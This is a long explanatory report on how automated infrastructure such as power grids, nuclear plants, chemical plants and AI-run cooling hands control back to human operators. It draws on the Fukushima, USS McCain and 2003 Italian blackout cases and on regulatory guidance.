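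For plant operators, this experiment is relevant mainly to new recruits. A trainee who learns to run a control room while AI chooses the actions may never acquire the knowledge that older colleagues risk forgetting. But the experiment tested learning within one session, and operators usually train for months under supervision. Neither study measured how people coped with an emergency after the AI had failed.

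### When the last manual operators retire

Bainbridge suspected in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. How soon a company runs out of former manual operators depends on staff turnover. If a control room has 20 dispatchers when it automates, one in 20 leaves each year, and every replacement has worked only with automation, about seven of the original 20 would remain after 20 years and four after 30.

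Staffing one post around the clock takes a little over four people, so after 30 years this control room could not quite keep an experienced manual dispatcher on duty at all times, even if nobody was ill or on holiday. Retirements are also less evenly spread than the example assumes. If the company hired most of its original staff within a few years, they could all retire at around the same time.

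Companies can call retired workers back, as Norsk Hydro did at some plants in 2019. A little evidence suggests that skills can survive decades without practice. Tatel mentions an experimenter who learned to type in the early 1910s and tested how fast he could relearn it after 25 years without practice, and again after 50, when he was over 80. But typewriter keyboards hardly change, while a retired dispatcher may return to a grid with new substations and equipment. Retired staff would be more useful as teachers before a failure, especially if they run the manual procedure with their successors and correct the written version as they go.

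### What practice can restore

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, she recommended simulators. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators who must react quickly and accurately need one that closely imitates the real plant. Dispatchers who direct crews by telephone mostly need the simple kind, because they have minutes to act. They can practise with a diagram, a few colleagues and someone reading out invented measurements.

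Short refresher sessions seem to help. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports from its own research that even minor refreshers help people retain complex skills, as does feedback during the original training. In *What should I do now?*, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, made fewer errors and responded faster. In a second trial, 45 people practised teamwork through a game at work, and their teamwork improved afterwards. *What should I do now?* also notes that refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping, while the chemical industry has no comparable standard.

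If dispatchers forgot at the average rate for accuracy, they would keep roughly half of what they had gained in training after six months, and less after a year. Frequent short sessions would therefore make more sense than one large annual exercise, although a large exercise can test things that a simulator leaves out, such as the paper forms that companies in the FERC study found they had to improve.

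Live drills also let dispatchers practise working out the state of the grid from scattered reports. They can get faster at collecting readings, marking up the diagram and spotting a report that doesn't fit the others.

Practice has to vary to help much in a real failure. The pilots in Casner's study who had sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and advised teaching general strategies instead. Trainers can at least choose faults the crew does not expect, since people who practise the same announced SCADA failure every year mostly learn how to pass that drill.

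## Which processes are too fast or too tightly linked for manual control?

Practice can make a crew faster, but protective equipment has to clear a short circuit on a high-voltage line in about a tenth of a second, before anyone could read the alarm. A worker who refills a water tower can be an hour late without any customer noticing. Most manual jobs fall between these extremes, and people can do them only if

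time available > time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the equipment + time to act

with a margin for things that go wrong. Nuclear regulators have worked out this comparison in detail, and their methods can be applied to other infrastructure.

### How nuclear regulators judge manual actions

*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide for its staff, covers actions that operators take outside the control room after a fire, such as closing a valve to keep a reactor safely shut down. The time available runs from the first sign that an action is needed to the moment when harm would follow. The time required includes fetching tools and procedures and checking that the action worked.

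The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. To call the action reliable, the plant must show that different crews can perform it dependably under varying conditions.

In one worked example, a fire threatens a plant's cooling-water system, and the crew needs 24 minutes to protect it. Detecting and locating the fire takes five minutes. Two operators then take three minutes to collect their instructions and four to reach their posts, so 12 minutes pass before anyone touches the equipment. They spend the other 12 pulling breakers, closing a valve, walking to another room and confirming each step with the control room.

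Six experts estimated that the same work would take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire, with water on the floor, stiff handwheels and poor communications. They disagreed most about the valve, which took four minutes to operate in the example and which they estimated would take between five and 14. After several such exercises, they recommended that the time available be at least twice the demonstrated time, or 48 minutes here. The NRC presented this as an illustration, not a fixed rule. The factor of two is expert judgement, since nobody timed crews in real fires.

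Reactor designers also have to assume that operators do nothing useful in the first minutes of an accident. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that automatic safety systems should cope without operator action for about 30 minutes. The guidance cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for work elsewhere on the site as examples of suitable minimum times.

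The 30-minute rule gives operators time to think and makes designers install a large enough automatic system. It does not measure how fast people respond. ONR explains that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when many alarms sound at once and they don't yet understand the situation. Simple jobs can be exempt, such as when a crane driver only has to stop the crane.

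When the control room directs work elsewhere on the site, ONR starts with the 30 minutes and adds time for communication, travel and the work itself. In the fire example, adding the 19 minutes that follow detection would bring the total to 49 minutes, almost the same as doubling the demonstrated time.

A power company could apply the same test to an overloaded line. Suppose the line can carry the overload for 20 minutes and someone has to open a breaker at a normally unstaffed substation. A crew 45 minutes away would arrive too late, however skilled, but a worker already at the panel could probably open the breaker in time if the dispatcher notices the overload and calls within the first few minutes.

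### From thousandths of a second to days

The time available varies enormously between processes. These are rough figures, and the exact values depend on the equipment.

| Process | Time before harm if nothing corrects it | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Current in a power converter | Thousandths of a second | Start it, stop it and set its output |
| Short circuit on a transmission line | Tenths of a second | Repair the line and reconnect it |
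| Grid frequency after the loss of a large plant | Seconds | Bring frequency back to normal once it has stopped falling |
| Runaway chemical reaction | Minutes | Sometimes trigger an emergency stop |
| Overloaded transmission line | Minutes to tens of minutes | Relieve it from a control room or staffed site |
| Water level in a tower | Hours | Visit the pump to start or stop it |
| Warmth in a heavy building | Many hours | Adjust heating valves by hand |

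Grid frequency is a useful case to calculate because it shows how little time even a very large system provides. Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 30,000 megavolt-amperes of running generators with an inertia constant of four seconds, and a plant supplying 1,000 megawatts suddenly disconnects. By the formula used earlier for a restarting grid, the frequency begins to fall at

50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 30,000) = 0.21 hertz per second

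In Britain, relays start to disconnect customers automatically when the grid frequency falls to 48.8 hertz, 1.2 hertz below normal. If nothing else responded, the frequency would reach that level in about six seconds.

Slowing the generators to the limit of 48.8 hertz releases less than 5 percent of the 120,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in their rotating parts. The full amount could in principle replace the missing plant for two minutes. Inertia alone would give a dispatcher two minutes before the frequency reached the limit only if the grid lost no more than 48 megawatts.

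In practice, governors start raising the output of other generators within a second or two, and the frequency usually stops falling before it reaches the limit. Dispatchers then have minutes to bring it back to normal by telephone.

Halving the inertia doubles the rate at which frequency falls, to 0.42 hertz per second, and leaves about three seconds to respond. Inertia can halve as wind farms, solar farms and batteries replace large rotating generators, because they connect through inverters that supply no inertia unless their controls are designed to imitate it. Batteries can make up for the lost inertia, but only under automatic control.

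### Equipment that needs control all the time

An inverter produces alternating current by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. The transistors tolerate little more than their rated current, so the controller has to limit a surge within milliseconds. A worker can disconnect the inverter or change its output target, but cannot do the switching by hand.

High-voltage direct current links, which carry power over long distances or between separate grids, are also too fast for manual control. A common type of converter fires its electronic valves 12 times in each cycle of the alternating current, or 600 times a second on a 50-hertz grid. Operators at the two ends can agree by telephone how much power to send, but if the converter's own controls fail, the link shuts down and the receiving grid loses that supply as suddenly as if a power station had tripped.

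Some chemical reactions leave more time but punish hesitation. A reaction that releases heat speeds up as it gets hotter, and a common rule of thumb is that its rate doubles with every 10 degrees Celsius. Suppose a vessel loses its cooling and starts to warm at one degree a minute. If the ingredients do not run out, then

time left (minutes) = 14.4 / current rate of warming (degrees per minute)

The first 10 degrees take 7.2 minutes, the next 10 take 3.6 and the next 10 take 1.8. An operator who waits for a 10-degree rise to be sure something is wrong has used half the time. Some reactors need constant correction even in normal operation, because a small rise in temperature adds more heat than the cooling system removes at its current setting. An operator might manage this by hand for a short time if the reaction is slow, but Bainbridge reported that even motivated people struggle to keep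 watching a display for more than about half an hour.

### When slow processes have to change together

People can also be unable to control a slow process by hand if many parts of it need adjusting together. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory of accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow calls a system *tightly coupled* when its steps cannot wait and must follow a fixed order, and it has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or find a substitute. Perrow classes dams, power grids and chemical plants as tightly coupled.

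Tight links between sites multiply the work of dispatching by phone. Suppose one dispatcher directs eight pump stations on a pipeline, and each station needs a new setting every half hour. If each call takes three minutes, the calls fill 24 of every 30 minutes, which is demanding but possible.

Now suppose that half of all adjustments disturb a neighbouring station enough to require another call. Half of those extra calls lead to further calls, and so on. In general:

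total calls = original calls / (1 − k)

where k is the average number of further adjustments that each adjustment causes. With k at one half, the calls double and would take 48 minutes of every 30. At k = 1 the stations never settle. A second dispatcher would bring the load back to 24 minutes each, but the two would also have to agree on every change that affected both their sections. None of these pumps is too fast for a person to control. Colonial's main lines would have posed the same problem in 2021.

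Perrow describes a related dilemma over who should make decisions. Tight coupling favours a central decision-maker, because events move quickly and only the centre can see the whole system, but complicated and unexpected interactions favour the people at the equipment, who can understand them better. A control room without SCADA is poorly suited to either role, because it has to piece together the state of the system from telephone reports, and the early ones may be out of date by the time the last arrives.

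Perrow concluded that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous ones. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups, which make a system more complicated, and that engineers can also simplify a system and remove links between its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

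A tank between two pump stations gives pipeline workers similar protection, because one station can then run late without immediately disturbing the next. Since Perrow also recommends loosening the links, the disagreement is mainly about how often owners can do so at an acceptable cost. Dulac and colleagues are less convincing about power grids. They deny that the systems a rival group studied, including grid management, were tightly coupled, but they give detailed support only for air traffic control and aircraft carriers. It is hard to describe a grid as loosely coupled when it can reach its limit six seconds after losing one plant.

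### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers had hours to do jobs that would normally take minutes, but they could not monitor the reactors or safely reach some of the equipment. Two early accounts are *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2011), by the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011), an interim report by the plant's owner, TEPCO. They agree on most events, but they are not independent because INPO got much of its information from TEPCO.

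The operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, but their fuel kept producing heat. Unit 1 could lose this heat through an isolation condenser, a tank of water that turns the reactor's steam back into liquid. At about 15:37 a tsunami flooded the unit's power supplies, including the system that distributed battery power. TEPCO believes that the loss of battery power triggered a signal meant to indicate a broken pipe, and that this signal closed the condenser's valves. The control room had gone dark, and operators could not tell whether the condenser was working.

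Workers set out at 17:19 to check the water level in the condenser but turned back at about 17:50 because radiation was above normal and they lacked suitable equipment. INPO cites calculations that water may have stopped covering the fuel around then, and that fuel damage might have begun an hour and a half later.

Operators read the reactor's pressure from a gauge in the reactor building, and others collected car batteries to power instruments in the control room. At 21:19 they finally got a reading of the water level, 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. It was probably too high, because water was boiling away inside the instrument's piping. The reading seemed to confirm that the condenser had been working, so the plant's emergency centre did not realise it had stopped.

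By midnight, pressure in the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor, was above its design limit. Workers needed to open two valves to release gas, but they had no procedure for doing this without power. They studied drawings in the control room and searched the damaged office building for instructions.

The first team left just after 9:00 the next morning. Much of the wait was because managers sought the government's agreement and then waited for nearby residents to leave, although the plant's procedures did not strictly require a completed evacuation. Operators in the control room could not talk to teams in the field, so they sent two people at a time and waited for each pair to return. Radiation limited each team to 17 minutes in the room with the second valve, and their breathing apparatus held 20 minutes of air.

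The first team opened its valve by hand and returned within about 15 minutes. The second team had to cross the more radioactive room and turned back before reaching its valve. One of its members had already received 106 millisieverts, above the emergency limit of 100. The control room did not send the third team.

Workers then tried to open the valve remotely, using temporary batteries and whatever compressed air was left in the pipes. When that did not clearly work, they found a small compressor in a contractor's office and used it to open a larger valve. Pressure fell at about 14:30, roughly five and a half hours after the first team had set out and more than 14 hours after the order to prepare. Until then, high pressure had kept almost all the water from a fire engine out of the reactor, and an hour after the pressure fell, hydrogen exploded in the building.

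Faster venting would have let in more water but probably could not have prevented the fuel damage, which may have begun nearly 14 hours before the first team left. The earlier failure to check the condenser may have mattered more. Even if workers had checked it, they might not have been able to restore cooling, because two of its valves were inside the containment, where they could not reach them.

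Workers may also have to keep a valve open after they first open it. At Unit 3 the next day, workers opened a vent valve with a cylinder of compressed air, but the valve closed again as the cylinder lost pressure. They replaced the cylinder and went to secure the valve open, but the heat in the room stopped them.

### What has to stay automatic

A function needs automatic equipment at the site if harm would occur before a person could act, if it needs continuous correction, or if the accident that makes it necessary could also keep people away. Examples include protective relays, generator governors, relays that disconnect customers at low frequency, the controls inside inverters and direct current converters, emergency cooling for reactors, and pressure relief on vessels where a reaction could run away. Valves that prevent flooding at an unstaffed waterworks may also qualify, even though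 water rises slowly.

This equipment should have its own sensors and power supply and work without messages from a control centre. Its designers also have to decide what it does when the power fails. Closing Unit 1's condenser valves would have been correct if a pipe had broken, but the pipe was intact and closing them cut off cooling. At Unit 2, operators restarted a steam-driven pump about two minutes before the flooding took out their controls, and it kept sending water to the reactor for almost three days.

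Operators still need some control over automatic safety equipment. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects them to be able to start a safety system manually, but not to be able to cancel one that is responding correctly. Outside emergencies, operators can take over slower work such as choosing output targets, refilling tanks and adjusting heat, if there are enough of them to coordinate the connected sites.

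If the local automation fails on a fast process, the crew should stop or disconnect the equipment rather than try to run the process by hand. The owner therefore needs to put a working stop control where people could still reach it during the accident.

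## Where does AI already control infrastructure, and how does it hand back control?

By late 2026, AI was moving valves at a chemical plant in Japan and adjusting the cooling in some data centres. Its known uses in the electricity industry were mostly advice and planning. When an AI system that controls equipment fails, an ordinary controller or a person has to take over, and engineers have to design that handback in advance.

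How hard it is to hand back control depends on how much authority the AI has. Some systems only advise an operator, who loses information if the AI fails but keeps control. Others set targets, such as a water temperature, for ordinary controllers to reach. If the AI stops, those controllers can keep working towards the last target, which gradually becomes out of date. A few AI systems command equipment directly. If the AI stops, the equipment may stay at its last setting while the process drifts.

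### Advice and planning on the grid

Utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven results and poor audit trails have held back wider use. One expert said most utilities could not reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why". Staff would need that information to take over from such a system.

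PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026, according to its strategy chief (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). PJM and Duke Energy already use AI in parts of the process for connecting new power plants (Canary Media, *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*). The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for similar planning (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). Because these tools are used for planning, a mistake could delay a project or distort a study but would not open a breaker.

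*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools that would support grid operators in real time. The funding isn't evidence that any control room relies on these tools. But according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in their "growing dependency".

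### Cooling and one distillation column

Data-centre cooling is the best-known case of AI setting targets. In 2016, Google began using a system that recommended changes for staff to make. Operators found this too much work, so by 2018 the company had let the AI change the settings itself at several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports energy savings of 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent nine months later. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a similar use of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score.

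Most data-centre operators are more cautious. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 71 percent of 613 respondents would trust a well-trained AI to analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31 percent would let it set cooling targets within fixed ranges, down from 35 percent a year earlier, and 16 percent would let it change the configuration of equipment. These figures measure what respondents would permit, so actual use could be lower.

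The clearest case of direct control is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover waste heat. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning program did this for 35 days without anyone having to take over. Yokogawa (2023), which developed the program with a Japanese university, announced that ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023 after almost a year of trials.

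Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the program has run for more than four years, which must include the trial period, and has cut steam use by about 40 percent compared with manual control. Yokogawa sponsored the article, and the figures come from an ENEOS manager. Even so, the column is a working installation with a long record, but it is only one part of one plant.

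Language models have a smaller role. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US agency CISA and eight other agencies, places them mostly in business systems and predictive models closer to the equipment. Singh and Levstik's talk *Semantic Blindness* (2026), about how 500,000 sensors confused a language model, presents an assistant from the company Phaidra that helps data-centre staff find and fix faults. Phaidra also advertises agents that use reinforcement learning and language models to manage liquid cooling, but its description does not make clear whether a language model ever chooses a setting.

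### How the cooling systems hand back control

Google's AI for data centre cooling runs in the cloud. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, chooses settings and checks them against limits written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checks the settings against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI still breaches a safety limit, the system automatically moves to a "neutral state", smoothly enough to avoid a jolt to the equipment. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and on-site rules then run the cooling.

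A later trial gives more detail. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related program on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, working with Trane, which supplies building controls. The program could change 12 settings, including the number of chillers running and the temperature of the water leaving each one. It made each decision as follows:

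1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits. One limit, for example, kept each chiller's target between 40 and 52 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 to 11 degrees Celsius).
2. Ten neural networks predicted how each combination would affect energy use and 24 measured conditions in the plant. The program rejected a combination if

   average prediction + spread between the ten predictions > permitted limit

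3. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 percent of decisions it tried a promising but less certain one to learn more.
4. The building's own management system ran safety checks and could alter the settings before passing them to the equipment.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 degrees Fahrenheit, and the networks predict 44.6 on average with a spread of 0.6. The average plus the spread is 45.2, so the program rejects the combination even though the average alone is within the limit.

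The building's rule-based controller had control by default. The AI could send settings, but they had no effect until an operator turned on a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The AI team or Trane could also turn the AI off, and Trane then had to use the switch again before the AI could resume.

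| | Google's data centres | Trane trials | ENEOS column |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's authority | Cooling settings | 12 cooling settings | Two valves |
| Separate safeguards | Local control system | Building management system | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks |
| Automatic return | After a breach of safety limits | After a large breach, or with no permitted action | Not described |
| What takes over | On-site rules | On-site rules | Plant's ordinary controls, with operators |
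| Unplanned returns reported | None described | Some, but no count | None in the 35-day test |

Real problems caused some of the automatic returns in the Trane trials. Occasionally the limits conflicted so badly that the AI had no action left to choose, and engineers had to work out with Trane which limits to relax. At other times, the engineers discovered a data fault only by noticing that the building had "kicked out" the AI. Some sensors were stuck on one value, and others used different units from the limits. A second check gives little protection against such faults if it relies on the same sensor.

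The trials also involved many planned handbacks, because control alternated between the AI and the rules, usually daily, for three months at each site. That could mean about 45 handbacks per site, or fewer if the trial paused. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every change from their results, in case the previous controller's choices still affected the plant. The limits also stopped chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so a controller taking over might have to wait before changing which chillers were running.

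These handbacks were easier than one in an emergency would be, because Trane had just tuned the ordinary rules for the trial and everyone knew when the change would happen. Going back to the rules would still keep both buildings cooled, and the main drawback would be higher energy use. The AI saved 9 percent on the campus and 13 percent in the commercial building, so consumption would rise by about 10 and 15 percent respectively.

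### When the fallback is a person

ENEOS chose this column for AI control because ordinary automation had not solved its control problem. Operators can stop the AI and return to the plant's conventional control system, whose alarms and interlocks stay active throughout. But they would then presumably have to resume adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, or 48 times in a 12-hour shift.

The operators were well prepared when the AI took control, because for six months they had reviewed its recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted. After more than four years of automatic operation, they may be out of practice. The 35-day run shows that the AI worked reliably, but not how well people would take over today.

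When control returns to a person, that person also has to be alerted. If a building silently returns to its ordinary rules, the cooling continues and engineers can investigate later, but if the ENEOS program stopped silently, the valves might stay still until an operator noticed the level changing or an alarm sounded.

### Who is steering? The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The crew lost track of which console controlled the steering, though the steering itself worked throughout and AI played no part.

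The ship could be steered from five places. At 04:36 the captain ordered a backup mode in which any of them could take over the steering without permission from the one in use. Shortly before 05:20 he noticed the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time, so he ordered a sailor at the neighbouring console to take over the engines. The steering also moved to that console at about 05:20:40. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The ships collided three minutes later.

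Two further mistakes tightened the turn. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau explains in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) that the transfer also unlinked the two engine throttles. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor slowed only the left engine, which pushed the bow further left.

Meanwhile, a team at the stern took over the steering, and the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left. The bureau attributes this to a steering test, while the US Navy's Naval Safety Command says the stern console was already set to that angle, unknown to the sailor who took control there. In either case, the rudder moved to a dangerous setting when control changed hands, the kind of jump Google's smooth transfer is meant to prevent.

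The bridge had an emergency button that would have returned steering to the helm, but nobody pressed it. According to NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker, pressing it when the helmsman first reported the problem would probably have avoided the collision. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, and several of the sailors had come from a ship with a different steering system. The NTSB also blamed fatigue and the design of the touch screens.

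The accident shows one difficulty in designing an off switch. An emergency override must work even if the current controller doesn't release control, because a failed controller may be unable to. But if every console has an override, people at one console may mistake a transfer of control to another for a failure. A safer design would reserve the override for one known place, show at every station which one has control, and match the settings before an ordinary transfer. Crews would also have to practise using the override, since the *McCain*'s crew had only three minutes to work out what had happened.

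### What the 2025 guidance recommends

The December 2025 guidance is voluntary and comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies ask owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person taking part in the decision, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

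Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. This would allow a system like the one at ENEOS, where nobody approves each valve movement but fixed limits and separate safety systems constrain the AI.

CISA and its partners recommend that every process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. They advise owners to decide in advance what level of poor performance triggers the switch, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency plans. The agencies warn that recovery may take longer when people cannot explain the AI's decisions, because errors are harder to diagnose, but they don't give measurements of how much longer. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, which would help with the gap that Wilden's expert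 described.

The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend clear operating procedures and training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. They also suggest that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. That probably helps their judgement, but an operator gets less practice from approving a recommended valve position than from choosing one.

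An owner could provide that practice by switching the AI off on a schedule, much as in the Trane trials. Manual control at ENEOS would use about two thirds more steam than AI control, so one 12-hour manual shift a month would raise the column's steam use by only about 1 percent. If four crews took turns, each would run the column by hand once every four months, before the point where Tatel found that half of trained accuracy had been lost.

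## Could AI-run systems end up in states that people cannot take over?

If the AI at ENEOS's distillation column stops, the operators have two valves and one liquid level to look after, and they have done that job before. Taking over would be harder if software had been running a whole network closer to its limits than people ever did. The argument that this could make takeover impossible has four premises:

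1. Software that optimises a system uses up margin that operators used to keep spare.
2. It coordinates more devices than people can direct.
3. Its settings make sense only together, so changing one at a time can do harm.
4. People who no longer run the system lose practice.

The conclusion is that when the software stops, people can neither hold the system in its current state nor move it safely to a simpler one. Both parts are necessary because operators who can't hold a state can often leave it by cutting output, which reduces service but avoids a collapse. AI hasn't controlled infrastructure for long enough to test this directly, so the best evidence comes from older kinds of automation.

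### How much can two lines carry?

Suppose two identical power lines connect two regions, and each can carry 1,000 megawatts indefinitely. Grid companies plan for *N-1 security*, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. If one line trips, the other takes the whole flow, so the pair may carry only 1,000 megawatts in total. Engineers call this *preventive* operation, because the flow is already low enough before anything fails.

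A line heats up gradually, so it can bear an overload for a while. Suppose each line can carry 1,300 megawatts for ten minutes, and automation can remove 300 megawatts in that time. The pair may then carry 1,300 megawatts. If one line trips, the automation brings the other back to 1,000 before it overheats. This is *curative* operation. In general, the permitted flow is the smaller of two figures:

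short-term rating

permanent rating + reduction achievable in time

*Long-Term Benefits of Network Boosters for Renewables Integration and Corrective Grid Security* (2021) gives typical short-term ratings as 10 to 30 percent above the permanent rating, so the example is at the top of that range.

If the automation fails while both lines are working, each line carries 650 megawatts and nothing overloads. Operators can hold this state until a line trips, and they can leave it by telephoning power stations to reduce the total to 1,000 megawatts. If that takes half an hour and the two lines have four faults a year between them, the chance of a fault in that time is about one in 4,400. If nobody notices the failure for a month and the lines stay fully loaded, the chance rises to about 28 percent. An alarm that reports the failure would therefore reduce the risk more than faster telephone calls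 would.

Those odds hold only if the two failures are independent, but a storm or an attack could cause both at once. Operators would then have ten minutes to relieve the overload. Suppose they take two minutes to notice and decide, and three to telephone the power stations. If the stations then reduce the flow by 30 megawatts a minute, they will have removed 150 megawatts by the ten-minute mark, and the line will still be overloaded. To remove the rest in time, operators would have to cut off customers using about 150 megawatts in the importing region, a much smaller loss of service than losing the second line would cause.

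### Italy, 28 September 2003

Swiss and Italian operators once had to make this kind of correction by telephone and failed, according to UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). UCTE was then the association of continental Europe's grid operators.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | A Swiss line trips after current jumps to a tree, overloading a second line |
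| 03:08 | An attempt to reconnect the first line manually fails |
| 03:11 | Swiss coordinators telephone Rome and ask Italy to import 300 MW less |
| About 03:16 | The second line reaches the end of the 15 minutes it can tolerate |
| 03:21 | The Italian reduction takes effect, but is too small |
| 03:25 | The second line trips, probably because it has sagged towards a tree |
| About 03:28 | Italy, cut off from its neighbours, blacks out |

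Operators restored the mainland by 17:00 and Sicily by 21:40, about 18 hours after the collapse.

The grid complied with the N-1 rule that night only because the Swiss coordinators could count on help from abroad. Italian storage plants were using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill, and stopping those pumps was the appropriate remedy. The coordinators asked for a reduction of less than a tenth of that amount. They didn't know about the 15-minute limit, had no formal agreement with Italy on stopping the pumps, and had one operator on shift.

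SFOE, the Swiss energy office, maintained that the coordinators had asked for help immediately and that the Italians reacted too slowly. UCTE's times show that ten minutes passed before the call and another ten before the reduction took effect. If the coordinators had asked for a large enough reduction within two minutes, and the Italians had still needed ten, it would have taken effect with three minutes to spare.

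Operators could therefore have brought this overload under control, though only narrowly. They had working control rooms, but they did not know how long they had to act and had no prepared instruction to follow. After the blackout, the countries reduced the permitted flow into Italy, particularly at off-peak hours, which restored some of the margin.

### Germany's grid boosters

German grid companies are now building *grid boosters* to make such corrections automatically. A grid booster is a large battery that supplies or absorbs power when a line fails. Consentec's *Beschaffung von Netzbooster-Kapazitäten als Systemdienstleistung* (2026), a study for the grid company Amprion, lists two projects under way, TransnetBW's at Kupferzell and TenneT's at Audorf and Ottenhofen. Amprion awarded the contract for a third, spread across Bavarian Swabia, in November 2025.

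*EEI Kolloquium 2022* (2022), a set of slides from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), describes a TenneT project with two batteries, each able to deliver 100 megawatts for an hour. The batteries start at the same moment, one absorbing power and the other supplying it, so the grid's frequency does not change. Conventional measures then take over from them. The automation gives operators up to an hour to arrange a lasting correction, whereas an overloaded line alone might have allowed them ten minutes.

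In a pilot called KuPilot, Amprion, TenneT and the power company RWE use a pumped-storage plant at Vianden and an offshore wind farm instead of batteries. When a particular circuit fails, an automatic signal shifts up to 200 megawatts within five minutes. Vianden also reserves enough energy for an hour. None of this requires AI, because the trigger is the loss of the circuit.

The rules for these schemes partly address the worry about lost margin. *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022) explains that the European grid code allows a temporary overload only if the grid company has defined the remedy beforehand. A company that knows its booster is out of service should therefore return to the lower, preventive limit. The danger, as in the two-line example, is that the booster fails unnoticed or at the moment it has to act.

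Sous, Kollenda and Moser (2022), in *Untersuchung des Einflusses einer Redundanzanforderung für kurative Maßnahmen auf das Potenzial*, propose a stricter rule for that case. Every curative measure would need a backup that uses different equipment, and without one the company would have to relieve the line in advance. The rule is a research proposal and is not in force. It would also take up time, because in the worst case the backup starts only after the main measure has failed. If each measure took five minutes, the two would use all ten minutes in the two-line example and leave no time for people to act.

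The savings explain why companies want to use this margin. Germany's grid operators regularly pay for *redispatch*, changing the output of power plants to relieve overloaded lines. In a simulation of the German grid in 2030, Sous and colleagues found that using offshore wind farms and pumped storage curatively, after a fault occurs, reduced the volume of preventive redispatch by 45 percent. Using direct current links this way reduced it by only about 6 percent.

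The example of boosters also supports the premise about lost practice. A booster on standby acts only if a line fails, so operators will seldom see one work, let alone have to do its job by telephone. They would have to practise that in drills, whether or not AI was involved.

### More devices than anyone can telephone

Dispatchers can easily direct two batteries by voice. Germany's regulator also approved a booster of ten 25-megawatt units at different sites in the Rhineland, although the latest draft of the national grid plan points to hiring privately owned batteries instead. At three minutes a call, one dispatcher would need half an hour to reach all ten sites, and five dispatchers would need six minutes. If 25,000 home batteries supplied the same 250 megawatts, dispatchers could not reach them all by telephone.

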